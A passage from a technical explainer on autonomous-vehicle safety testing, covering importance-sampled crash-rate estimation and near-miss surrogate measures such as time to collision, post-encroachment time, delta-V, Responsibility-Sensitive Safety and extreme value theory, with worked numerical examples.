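| Weight (road share divided by test share) | 0.0002 | About 2 |
| Runs | 500 | 500 |
| Expected crashes | 10 | 0 |

The tester adds up the weights of the crashes and divides by the total number of runs. Ten crashes with a weight of 0.0002 each add up to 0.002, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives the correct rate of two in a million. This estimate is about as precise as one from 5 million ordinary encounters, which would also produce about ten crashes.

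The general formula is:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum over all runs of c × p(x)/q(x)

Here c is 1 if the run ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. The encounter x in that run has probability p(x) on the road, and the tester chose it with probability q(x). If the tester samples encounters as they occur on the road, every weight is 1 and the formula becomes crashes divided by runs. The formula gives a crash rate per encounter, which the tester multiplies by the number of encounters per mile to get a rate per mile.

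The estimate is correct on average if q(x) is above zero for every encounter that can happen on the road and end in a crash. If all 1,000 runs included the cut-in, q(x) would be zero for ordinary driving, and the test would miss any crashes that happen there.

### Importance sampling in continuous traffic

Early studies applied the method to single manoeuvres. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) cites one that evaluated lane changes 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving. In continuous traffic, many cars make a new decision every second, and the weight of a test is the product of the weights of all the altered decisions. With 50 altered decisions, each made 1.25 times more or less likely, the test's weight could range from about 0.00001 to 70,000.

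Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by altering very few decisions. Their method adapts the traffic to the vehicle under test as the simulation runs:

1. Simulated cars drive as people did in recordings from Michigan. Once a second, each car chooses from 33 manoeuvres: 31 levels of braking or acceleration, and a lane change to either side.
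2. For each nearby car, the program multiplies the natural probability of every manoeuvre by the estimated probability that it would lead to a crash. The vehicle under test is a black box, so the estimate comes from a simpler driving model that stands in for it.
3. The program selects the car with the highest total. If no car can do anything dangerous, all of them continue to drive naturally.
4. The selected car follows its natural behaviour with a probability ε, for which 0.5 is a good general choice. Otherwise, it chooses among the dangerous manoeuvres in proportion to the values from step 2.
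5. The program records the weight of each altered decision and multiplies these weights together at the end of the test.

These steps reproduce the cut-in example when ε is 0.5 and there is one dangerous manoeuvre, which drivers make one time in 10,000. The selected car then makes the manoeuvre about half the time, with a weight of 0.0002.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated driving systems on 400-metre stretches of highway. They altered less than 2 per cent of nearby cars' manoeuvres, which made the second system crash in 4.6 per cent of tests. After weighting, its crash rate was one per 1.54 million miles.

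In a later version, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*) trained a neural network to set how often the selected car makes a dangerous manoeuvre. They used only the moments that could lead to a crash as training data, because the network learned almost nothing from the rest. They also used the network with a real car running Autoware, driving on two tracks among simulated vehicles.

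The table shows how many tests each system needed for an estimate within about 30 per cent of the crash rate, at 90 per cent confidence:

| System and setting | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulated system, 2021 method | 43.9 million | 87,400 | About 500 times |
| Second simulated system, 2021 method | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |
| Simulated system, two-lane highway, 2023 method | 190 million | 91,000 | About 2,100 times |
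| Real car, highway track, 2023 method | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car, Mcity, 2023 method | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

The speed-ups for the real car depend on a calculated figure of 25 million tests, which nobody drove on a track. The car must have had at least about 25 virtual crashes to reach the precision in 156 tests, which implies very demanding traffic. The speed-up also varies. When Feng and colleagues repeated the 2021 evaluation of the second system with three values of ε, it needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, compared with 23,200 in the main experiment.

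### How a weighted estimate can go wrong

The weights depend on how often people behave in each way. If the tester assumes that drivers make the dangerous cut-in once in 10,000 encounters but they actually make it once in 5,000, the true crash rate is four in a million instead of the estimated two, and extra runs will not correct the error. Recordings contain few examples of the rarest behaviour. If a set of recordings contains three dangerous cut-ins, the long-run average for sets of that size could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8, and this fourteenfold range carries over to the crash rate. The tester should therefore report uncertainty from both human behaviour and the number of runs.

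Recordings of normal driving also contain too few human errors. To add them, Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles, then adjusted the error rates until the mix of simulated crashes resembled real crash statistics. This improves the model but checks it only against crashes between human drivers, who might behave differently around an automated vehicle that brakes earlier than they expect.

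*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for these probabilities by measuring what proportion of all possible scenarios is risky for a vehicle. The paper argues that this proportion ranks highly automated vehicles in about the same order as crash rates would. However, the proportion is not a crash rate, so a tester cannot use it to predict how many crashes a fleet will have.

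Extreme weights can make an estimate depend on a single run. Suppose nine of the ten crashes in a 1,000-run test each have a weight of 0.0002 and the tenth has a weight of 0.02. The tenth crash accounts for 92 per cent of the estimate, which is hardly more reliable than an estimate from one crash. If ε is 0.5, no single decision can have a weight above 2, but a run with ten altered decisions can still have a weight of 1,024. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes calculating with logarithms to keep such products numerically stable, but this doesn't make the estimate less dependent on a few runs. A tester should report the largest share of the estimate that any one crash contributes.

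The most serious problem is a type of failure that the tester did not expect. In the cut-in example, the 500 other encounters all ended without a crash, which gives an upper bound of 0.6 per cent on the crash probability in ordinary driving, 3,000 times the estimated crash rate. A single crash in those 500 runs would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate from two in a million to two in a thousand. The estimate of two in a million is therefore sound only if other evidence shows that the vehicle almost never crashes in ordinary encounters.

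Weng and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on how well the tester chooses which encounters to stage more often. As long as every possible crash has some chance of occurring in the test, a poor choice in theory only makes the estimate slower to settle, but in practice the estimate can appear to settle too low because the test has not yet produced the rare crashes with large weights. Feng, Sun and colleagues saw such an underestimate when they trained the network on traffic it was controlling. They corrected it by collecting the training data with a fixed rule instead.

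They then checked the corrected method against 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic, and the crash rates agreed for each type of crash. At the rate they report, those tests contained only about 37 crashes, too few to check the rarest types well. Neither of their methods varied the weather, and the 2021 simulation had only highway traffic with no pedestrians or cyclists. A low estimated crash rate in such a simulation therefore doesn't show that a vehicle can detect a pedestrian in the rain.

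### Why hand-picked cases do not give a crash rate

Hard cases can make a vehicle's crash rate look far too high, just as easy ones can raise its score. Suppose a car crashes in 20 per cent of hard left turns and in no easy ones. In a test where half the left turns are hard, it would crash in 10 per cent of them overall. On a road where one left turn in 1,000 is hard, it would crash in only 0.02 per cent.

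The same reasoning applies to the 2.56 per cent of left-turn runs in which Autoware crashed. Liu and colleagues state that this part of their assessment does not estimate a crash rate. They estimated the rate in a separate test with weighted traffic, which gave about three crashes per 1,000 miles.

To calculate a crash rate, a tester needs to know how likely each case was to enter the test, and that probability is unknown when an expert picks the cases by judgement. Myers and Saigol propose a simpler design than altering traffic second by second. The tester chooses how many runs each scenario gets, but draws the cases within a scenario at random, in proportion to how often they occur on the road. If a scenario mixes easy and hard cases, the tester can split it, for example into cut-ins with gaps above and below 15 metres, and give the harder group more runs.

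The acceptable share of runs ending in a severe crash is the tolerated crash rate divided by how often the vehicle encounters the scenario. Suppose a regulator tolerates one severe crash per 10 million hours in each scenario. If the vehicle encounters the scenario once an hour, the acceptable share is one in 10 million runs, and the tester needs about 30 million runs without a severe crash to show that the vehicle stays within that limit. If the vehicle encounters the scenario once in 100 hours, about 300,000 such runs are enough.

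### After a software update

All these calculations assume that the vehicle stays the same, but developers change their software often. Feng, Yan and colleagues note that a changed vehicle may need a completely new test. Kalra and Paddock point out that verifying a change in performance on the road takes many millions of miles.

Suppose the old version of the software completed 299 clean runs of a test case and the new version has completed 59. The upper bound on the new version's crash probability is 0.8 per cent if the old runs still count and 5 per cent if they don't. They should count only if the update could not have changed how the car behaves in that case. A new layout for the passenger's screen probably could not, but a retrained perception network could change the car's behaviour in almost any case. An outside tester may have only the developer's description of the update to judge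 this from.

After an update, a tester can keep some of the evidence from the old version by comparing the two versions in simulation. The tester runs both through the same randomly drawn cases, with the same random seed, and checks whether the car follows the same path. The new version's crash probability cannot exceed the old version's plus the probability that the two behave differently. If the two versions match in all 299 cases, the upper bound on the probability that they differ is 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the old version's crash probability has the same bound at the same confidence, the new version's bound is 2 per cent. The confidence falls to 90 per cent because either of the two bounds could be wrong. This method works only if the simulator gives identical results when a run is repeated and reproduces the part of the vehicle that changed. After a major update, the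 paths will differ in most cases and the tester will have to start again.

Repeated attempts increase the chance that a developer passes the test by luck. Suppose a developer submits 14 successive versions, each with a 5 per cent chance of crashing on each run, to a test that requires 59 clean runs. Each version has just under a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 50 per cent. A tester who reports a pass should therefore also report how many earlier versions failed.

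## Measuring how close a run came to a crash

Surrogate safety measures come from the study of road junctions, where crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a new layout is safer. In the late 1960s, researchers at General Motors began to study near misses instead, according to *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018), a manual for observers. *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (Hayward, 1972) proposed measuring a near miss by the time left until the two vehicles would collide.

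In 1987, the Swedish researcher Hydén arranged traffic events in a pyramid. Ordinary encounters form the wide base, with slight conflicts, serious conflicts and crashes above them and fatal crashes at the tip. If researchers knew how the sizes of the layers were related, they could estimate how often the rare events at the top happen by counting the more common ones below. Researchers disagree about the shape of the base. *In search of the severity dimension of traffic events* (Laureshyn, De Ceunynck and colleagues, 2017) cites researchers who think that very mild encounters are also uncommon, because drivers accept moderately small gaps to save time.

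Observers using the Swedish technique watch for the moment when a road user first brakes or swerves to avoid a collision. They estimate that person's speed and the time left before impact, which together give the severity. Observers train for a week. Thirty hours of observation at one site used to yield enough serious conflicts for an analysis, but more recent work found 75 to 80 hours barely enough because roads in developed countries have become much safer. In a scenario-based test, instruments replace the observer's estimates.

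### Time to collision

Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. If the vehicle under test is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary car 12 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. It is also 1.2 seconds if the speed is 20 m/s and the gap is 24 metres.

Time to collision suits encounters in which one vehicle approaches another from behind in the same lane. It is undefined when the gap is not shrinking, even if the gap is dangerously small. If one car follows 5 metres behind another, both at 20 m/s, they have no time to collision, but the follower will probably crash if the leader brakes hard. A tester can detect this danger with time headway, which *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) calculates by dividing the gap by the follower's speed, giving 0.25 seconds in this example.

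A modified version of time to collision accounts for acceleration and braking. If a moving car ahead brakes at 4 m/s² when the gap is 12 metres and the closing speed is 10 m/s, the vehicles meet when 10t + 2t² = 12. This gives 1.0 second, instead of the 1.2 seconds calculated from a constant closing speed.

### Required deceleration as a score

The two encounters are equally dangerous as measured by time to collision, but the faster car must brake twice as hard. The required deceleration is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, as in the earlier cut-in example. If the vehicle takes half a second to react, it has only 7 metres left for braking in the slower encounter and 14 metres in the faster one.

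| | 12 m gap, 10 m/s | 24 m gap, 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Required deceleration, braking at once | 4.2 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |
| Required deceleration, after half a second | 7.1 m/s² | 14.3 m/s² |
| Braking at 7.8 m/s² after half a second | Stops 0.6 m short | Hits the car at 13.5 m/s |

The last row uses the braking limit for dry asphalt given earlier. The slower car has just enough room to stop, but the faster one would hit the stationary car even if it braked immediately.

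The tester scores a run by calculating required deceleration at every moment and reporting the highest value. Required deceleration rises while the vehicle delays braking and falls once it brakes harder than necessary. *HERMES* (2026), which predicts conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, describes required deceleration as a more direct measure of the evasive action an encounter requires.

The score means little unless the state of the road is known, because a vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² on dry asphalt but not on wet. One solution is to divide the available distance by the shortest possible stopping distance. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) call this ratio the proportion of stopping distance in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*. If it is below 1, the vehicle cannot stop in time. The ratio is 1.9 in the first encounter and 0.94 in the second, assuming dry asphalt and no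 reaction delay.

Both versions consider only braking, so they ignore the chance to swerve and the danger from a truck close behind.

### Time spent below a threshold

A single worst value does not show how long the danger lasted. Time-exposed time to collision is the total time that the value stays below a threshold. Time-integrated time to collision also counts how far below the threshold it falls:

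- time exposed = number of samples below the threshold × sampling interval
- time integrated = sum of (threshold − time to collision) over those samples × sampling interval

These measures are useful for long encounters, such as a drive in dense traffic where a vehicle repeatedly comes too close to the one ahead. They can mislead when runs end in a crash. In the same two encounters, with braking at 7.8 m/s² after half a second and a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the slower car spends 1.7 seconds below the threshold and stops safely. The faster car spends 1.3 seconds below it, because it crashes. The time-integrated value is also lower for the faster car, at 1.2 seconds squared compared with 1.5, so both measures make the crash look milder than the safe stop. A tester should therefore count crashes separately and use these measures only for the other runs.

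### Pedestrians and other crossing traffic

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at 10 m/s and is 20 metres away when a pedestrian starts running across at 3 m/s. The pedestrian starts 2 metres outside the car's path, which is 2.3 metres wide, including an allowance for the pedestrian's body. The pedestrian leaves the path after 1.4 seconds and the car arrives after 2.0 seconds, so the post-encroachment time is about 0.6 seconds.

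This encounter has no time to collision, because the car and the pedestrian would miss each other even if neither changed speed. But the margin is small, and the car would hit the pedestrian if they ran at 2.1 m/s. Post-encroachment time is the better measure here because it shows how narrow the miss was.

Near misses without a collision course are common. Laureshyn and colleagues filmed a junction in Minsk for three days and analysed 1,165 left turns made in front of an oncoming vehicle. In only 247 of them were the two vehicles ever on a collision course, which is when a time to collision can be calculated. Half of the 20 most severe encounters, by the researchers' own measure, had no time to collision at any point.

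Post-encroachment time has blind spots of its own:

- It has no value if the pedestrian stops before entering the car's path. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) used the lowest time to collision as well, partly to cover such cases.
- It does not include speed, so a gap of 0.6 seconds counts the same behind a slow delivery robot as behind a truck at 20 m/s.
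- Emergency braking makes it longer. Suppose a car turns left across the path of an oncoming car that is 30 metres away at 10 m/s, and the turn takes 2.5 seconds. At a steady speed the oncoming car would arrive after 3 seconds, half a second after the turning car has gone. If it brakes hard and arrives after 4.5 seconds, the post-encroachment time is a comfortable 2 seconds.

The tester can deal with the last problem by using the time at which the oncoming car would have arrived if it had not braked. In the example, the result is half a second. Salah and colleagues list this version as "initially attempted post-encroachment time". They also note that the ordinary version can be calculated only once the second road user arrives, so it cannot trigger a warning in the same encounter. This doesn't matter to a tester who analyses the recording afterwards.

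Laureshyn and colleagues prefer a measure called T2, the time until the second road user reaches the point where the two paths cross. T2 equals the time to collision when the road users are on a collision course, and it still has a value when they aren't. In the crosswalk example, T2 is 2.0 seconds at the start whether the pedestrian runs at 2.1 or 3 m/s. It therefore doesn't jump or disappear when a small change of speed turns a hit into a narrow miss.

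### Two-dimensional measures

Newer measures project the outlines of both road users forward across the road surface and find when the outlines first overlap. If the pedestrian in the example walks at 1.5 m/s, they are in the car's path from 1.3 to 2.9 seconds after the start. The car reaches them after 2.0 seconds, which is the two-dimensional time to collision.

The same calculation works for turns, lane changes and curved roads. Salah and colleagues report that the ordinary formula can differ from the two-dimensional result by roughly 20 per cent, even at values under 1.5 seconds. But the two-dimensional version needs more information, including each road user's size and heading. A 2-degree error in the measured heading shifts the predicted position 20 metres ahead by 0.7 metres, which can turn a predicted miss into a predicted hit.

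A simpler measure for crossing paths compares the times at which two cars are predicted to reach a fixed point. Li, Temmen and colleagues (2026) use it in *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* for cars entering a roundabout. They subtract 2 metres from each car's distance to the crossing point to allow for its length, divide by its speed, and take the difference between the two times. If the entering car is 22 metres away at 10 m/s and the circulating car is 14 metres away at 8 m/s, they would arrive after 2.0 and 1.5 seconds, half a second apart. The score for the encounter is the smallest difference during the approach. This measure doesn't require the cars' outlines or headings, but the difference can be small even when both cars are far away and have plenty of time to react.

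### How hard the collision would have been

A near miss at walking pace and one on a fast road can have the same time to collision. To include the likely injuries, researchers use the change of velocity that each road user would undergo in a collision, known as delta-V. If the two stick together after impact, the change for road user 1 is:

delta-V₁ = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the road users' masses, v₁ and v₂ are their speeds, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is their relative speed, and the lighter road user takes the larger share of it. When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's share is 95 per cent.

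If the cars in the two stationary-car encounters have equal masses and do not brake, delta-V is 5 m/s in the first and 10 m/s in the second. Laureshyn and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the share of two-vehicle crashes that kill someone rises with about the fourth power of delta-V. By that rule, the second crash would be about 16 times as likely to be fatal.

Delta-V alone doesn't measure how close the crash was. Laureshyn and colleagues combine delta-V with closeness in a measure called Extended Delta-V. They assume that both road users brake for the time t they have left, which reduces each speed from v₀ to v₀ − at, and calculate delta-V from the reduced speeds. They set the deceleration a to 4 m/s² for normal braking and 8 m/s² for emergency braking. With 1.2 seconds left and emergency braking, the approaching cars slow to 0.4 and 10.4 m/s, so Extended Delta-V is 0.2 m/s in the first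 encounter and 5.2 m/s in the second.

This separates the encounters well but overstates the impact speeds. A braking car takes longer than 1.2 seconds to cover the gap, so it has more time to slow down. At 8 m/s², the first car would stop with almost 6 metres to spare and the second would hit at 4 m/s. For a straight approach, calculating the impact speed from the distance, as √(v² − 2ad), is more accurate.

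In Minsk, 564 of the 1,165 left turns had an Extended Delta-V above zero assuming normal braking, and 104 did assuming emergency braking. The ranking of encounters by severity also depended heavily on the measure. The most severe encounter assuming emergency braking, in which two cars missed each other by 0.08 seconds, ranked 409th by delta-V without braking.

The assumption of steady braking does not suit pedestrians or cyclists. A pedestrian can stop almost at once or jump back, and cyclists often swerve. In a test with a dummy, which does none of these things, the tester can apply the assumption to the vehicle alone.

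### Measures that assume reasonable responses

Time to collision assumes that nobody does anything. Another family of measures asks whether the vehicle has left itself enough room if others behave badly within reasonable limits. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. For two cars in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is:

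gap = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car may brake as hard as b_max. The rear car may accelerate at rate a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. If the calculated gap is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, 30 metres apart. If the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a half-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the safe gap is 40 metres. The rear car is therefore too close, even though time to collision is undefined because the gap is steady. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap unsafe, then under the rules the vehicle behind is not at fault for the short gap as long as it brakes as required.

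The weakness of this measure is that its verdict depends on the assumed limits. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe gap falls to 22 metres and the same 30-metre gap becomes acceptable. A manufacturer and a tester could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same recording. Weng and colleagues criticise this family of measures, including the Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric, because the results depend on assumptions that mostly do not hold in real traffic. The tester should fix the limits before the test and publish them with the results.

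### Measures learned from recorded driving

Probabilistic measures estimate the chance that an encounter will lead to a crash or near miss. *PRISMA* (2023) describes a method for deriving such measures over a set period, such as the next 10 seconds. Each measure depends on the recorded traffic used to build it, so one based on motorway data may not suit a city street.

Crashes are too rare in most recordings to train a measure of collision risk on them directly. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) instead train a neural network only on everyday driving, without labels for crashes or risk, in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*. The network learns how much space road users normally leave in each situation, and the measure scores how unusually small the current gap is.

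The calculation has three steps:

1. The network receives a description of the encounter, including the sizes, speeds and directions of the two vehicles.
2. It predicts the range of gaps that people normally leave in that situation. The logarithm of the gap is assumed to follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. The score is the share of normal gaps that are larger than the present gap s, which is ½[1 − erf((ln s − μ)/(σ√2))]. The function erf is a standard way to calculate areas under a bell curve.

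As an invented example for the two stationary-car encounters, suppose drivers approaching a stationary car typically have 30 metres left at 10 m/s and 90 metres left at 20 m/s, with σ at 0.4 in both cases. The 12-metre gap at 10 m/s is then smaller than 98.9 per cent of normal gaps, and the 24-metre gap at 20 m/s is smaller than 99.95 per cent. The measure therefore ranks the faster encounter as more dangerous without using a braking formula.

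Jiao and colleagues tested the measure on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes, and report that it gave a median of 2.6 seconds to prevent a collision. It also works for vehicles approaching from any direction. Researchers have begun to use it on automated vehicles, and *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a variant to recordings of them in traffic.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that an unusual gap can be safe and a common one dangerous. This matters particularly for automated vehicles, because the measure uses human habits to define what is normal. A vehicle that reacts faster than a person might follow more closely without added risk and still get a bad score. If human drivers routinely tailgate on a certain road, tailgating there would look safe.

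Li, Zhong and colleagues train their own network to rank pairs of moments by danger. They train it to rank a moment just before a crash as more dangerous than an earlier one, any moment in a conflict as more dangerous than one in ordinary driving, and any moment as more dangerous if the gap is smaller or the closing speed is higher. On crashes from a dataset they had not used for training, the network's warnings came 6.0 seconds before impact on average, compared with 2.6 seconds for the measure based on unusual gaps. Both figures use warning thresholds at which at least 90 per cent of warnings were correct.

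An early warning is valuable in a car, but a tester needs to explain why one run scored worse than another. The network's learned score does not show whether the vehicle drove too fast, got too close or braked too late. Two laboratories that train their networks on different recordings would also get different scores for the same run. For now, a tester can use a learned score to find suspicious runs and a simple measure to report on them.

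Risk-field measures, another recent family, treat every vehicle, pedestrian and road edge as the source of a field of risk that gets stronger closer to it. They can include several road users at once, while most older measures handle only pairs. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* that calculating a detailed field for every moment of a large dataset takes too much computing, so they train a network to predict the result instead.

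### Where to set the threshold

Salah and colleagues and *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* both conclude that no single measure suits every encounter. No single threshold does either. A common threshold for time to collision is 1.5 seconds. For post-encroachment time, Salah and colleagues cite a limit as high as 6 seconds, compared with the 1 second applied to Autoware's crosswalk runs at Mcity. Raising the Mcity limit to 2 seconds would increase the count of serious conflicts from six to ten.

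*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that time to collision has no agreed danger threshold except at very low values, because many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. It concludes that such measures are reliable for ranking encounters but not for estimating absolute risk.

Part of the difficulty is that a fixed threshold means different things at different speeds. A vehicle that reacts after r seconds and brakes at a m/s² can stop in time only if the time to collision is at least r + v/(2a). With a half-second reaction and the earlier braking limits, the lowest values are:

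| Closing speed | Dry asphalt | Wet asphalt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.1 s | 1.5 s |
| 20 m/s | 1.8 s | 2.5 s |

At 10 m/s on a dry road, a threshold of 1.5 seconds leaves some room for error. At 20 m/s on a wet road, a vehicle could still be above the threshold when braking can no longer prevent a crash. Testers who want one limit for all speeds should therefore base it on required deceleration. Otherwise, they should calculate a time limit for each test case. Publishing every run's value lets readers apply their own limits.

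### Sampling rate and position error

Video at 10 frames per second can record each road user's arrival or departure up to a tenth of a second late. A true post-encroachment time of 0.95 seconds could therefore be measured as anything from 0.85 to 1.05 seconds, which is enough to move a run across a one-second limit. At the 100 samples per second that Euro NCAP requires, the error is a tenth as large.

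A high sampling rate creates a different problem by magnifying position errors when the tester calculates speed. If two positions a hundredth of a second apart are each wrong by 3 centimetres in opposite directions, the calculated speed is wrong by 6 m/s. Testers smooth the data with filters, but a strong filter can also flatten a real burst of braking. The tester should use the same filter for every vehicle and report which one.

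Time to collision is particularly sensitive when the closing speed is low, because an error in the gap changes the result by that error divided by the closing speed. The table compares two moments with the same true value:

| | 12 m gap, 10 m/s | 1.2 m gap, 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| True time to collision | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Gap wrong by up to 0.3 m | 1.17 to 1.23 s | 0.9 to 1.5 s |
| Closing speed wrong by up to 0.2 m/s | 1.18 to 1.22 s | 1.0 to 1.5 s |
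| Both | 1.15 to 1.26 s | 0.75 to 1.88 s |

A vehicle creeping forward in a queue can therefore appear to have a series of near misses. Required deceleration helps to distinguish these from real near misses. It is only 0.4 m/s² in the right-hand column, compared with 4.2 m/s² in the left. The tester can also ignore moments when the closing speed is below a stated minimum.

Losing track of a road user is a more serious error than getting its position wrong. Salah and colleagues warn that roadside tracking systems tend to lose road users or confuse them with one another near the point of conflict, where one may block the view of another. A system with good average accuracy can therefore still fail in the closest encounters. Satellite receivers on the car and the target avoid this problem on a test track, but a tester who films public roads should check the tracks of the closest encounters by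 eye.

### Which moment of the run to report

The slower car in the stationary-car example has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds at the start. Half a second later, when the car begins to brake, the time to collision is 0.7 seconds. It falls further during braking, to a minimum of 0.4 seconds when the car is 1.2 metres from the stationary car and moving at 3 m/s.

Time to collision at the start of a run describes the test case. Its value when braking begins, which the Swedish technique uses, shows how late the vehicle responded. The minimum shows how close the encounter came to a crash, but it depends on a single sample taken at short distance, where measurement errors have a large effect. With an error of 0.3 metres in the gap, for example, the true minimum could be between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. Some researchers use the 15th percentile instead, which reduces the effect of one bad sample but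 can hide a brief real danger.

The average time to collision over a run is a poor measure of how close the run came to a crash. It rises if the recording starts earlier, when the car is still far away. It also rises at the end, because time to collision grows without limit as the car comes to a stop.

### Who had priority

A post-encroachment time of 0.6 seconds is a bad result for a car that passed behind a pedestrian on a marked crosswalk, because the car should have given way. The same time might be a good result if the pedestrian ran out from between parked cars and the car braked as hard as it could. The test case therefore has to specify who should give way.

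The tester also needs to record who prevented the crash. With a scripted dummy, any evasive action comes from the vehicle under test, but simulated drivers that react can avoid a crash that the vehicle's mistake would have caused. In the left-turn example, the turning car has a post-encroachment time of 2 seconds only because the oncoming car, which had priority, braked hard. If the turning car is the vehicle under test, the tester should report the other car's braking as part of the result.

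## Whether near-miss measures predict crashes

Testers use near-miss measures on the assumption that a vehicle with fewer or milder conflicts will also have fewer crashes. This can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Ranking:** a vehicle or junction with a worse near-miss score than another also has a higher crash rate.
- **Number:** the scores predict how many crashes will happen.
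- **Severity:** the scores predict how badly people will be hurt.

A near-miss measure can rank vehicles correctly by crash rate and still predict the rates badly. A vehicle with twice as many conflicts as another might have 10 per cent more crashes or ten times as many. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two software versions, but comparing a vehicle with the human benchmark requires an estimate of its crash rate.

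### Evidence from human traffic

Most validation studies compare places rather than vehicles, because road authorities record crashes by location. Researchers count conflicts at several junctions and check whether the junctions with more conflicts also have more crashes.

In one such study, researchers observed nine junctions with traffic lights in Denmark, Norway and Sweden for 24 hours each and measured every encounter between a cyclist and a turning motor vehicle. Junctions with more conflicts tended to have more crashes, but a simple count of encounters predicted crashes about as well, so the conflict measures mostly reflected how busy each junction was.

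The link with crashes almost disappeared when the researchers counted only times to collision below 1.5 seconds or post-encroachment times below one second, even though stricter limits should pick out the most dangerous encounters. The junction with the highest crash estimate, 3.1 a year, had one encounter below 1.5 seconds that day, while a junction with an estimate of 0.15 a year had three. Such small counts depend heavily on chance. Once the researchers allowed for the number of encounters, time to collision with a limit of 3 to 4 seconds gave the best results.

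Johnsson, Laureshyn and Dágostino (2021), in *A relative approach to the validation of surrogate measures of safety*, tested only whether near-miss measures could correctly rank two junction designs for cyclists by safety. Earlier research had found one of the designs to be safer. At six junctions in Denmark and the Netherlands, minimum time to collision did better than post-encroachment time. But with only two designs to rank, a measure unrelated to safety would still get the order right half the time.

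The largest study uses hard braking, a cruder sign of a near miss. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard-braking events from cars connected to Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking per mile had higher crash rates, even after allowing for road type, ramps and number of lanes. But the link was much stronger in Virginia. If the study's model uses natural logarithms, twice the hard-braking rate goes with 17 per cent more crashes in Virginia and only 1.4 per cent more in California. Hard braking can therefore help to rank roads, but a formula from one state would give wrong crash numbers in the other.

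The ratio of near misses to crashes also varies between studies of individual drivers. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* uses 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes, or about 11 near-crashes per crash, from the 100-Car study, in which researchers put instruments in ordinary Americans' cars for a year. A later and larger American study, which *Crashing Left vs. Right* analyses, recorded 2,272 near-crashes and 1,465 crashes, or about 1.6 per crash. The later study counted any contact with an object as a crash, and even a single tyre leaving the road. A tester who used a ratio from one study without checking how it defined crashes and near-crashes could be wrong by a factor of seven.

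Konrad, Dabiri and colleagues (2025) cite a 2021 review that concluded nobody had definitively validated the relationship between conflicts and crashes, even in real traffic.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates how often events more extreme than any on record will occur. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. In road safety, the recorded events are near misses and the more extreme event is a crash. The method doesn't need crash records or a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes, a ratio that *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes as hard to keep stable.

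The calculation has five steps:

1. Find the worst value in each encounter, such as the minimum time to collision.
2. Choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters below it. The threshold has to exclude ordinary driving but leave enough encounters to analyse. Analysts try several and look for a range in which the fitted curve stays stable.
3. Work out how far each encounter went past the threshold. A time to collision of 1.1 seconds is 0.4 seconds past it. Then fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to these amounts. It gives the share of encounters that go further than y past the threshold as (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out.
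4. Extend the curve to the point of contact, where time to collision is zero and y is 1.5 seconds. The result is the estimated probability that an encounter below the threshold ends in a crash.
5. Multiply by the number of encounters below the threshold and divide by the distance driven.

Suppose a vehicle has 200 encounters below 1.5 seconds in 10,000 miles, and the fitted values are 0.25 for σ and −0.10 for ξ. The share of these encounters that end in contact is (1 − 0.1 × 1.5/0.25)^10, or about one in 10,000. Multiplying by 200 gives 0.021 crashes in 10,000 miles, or 2.1 per million miles.

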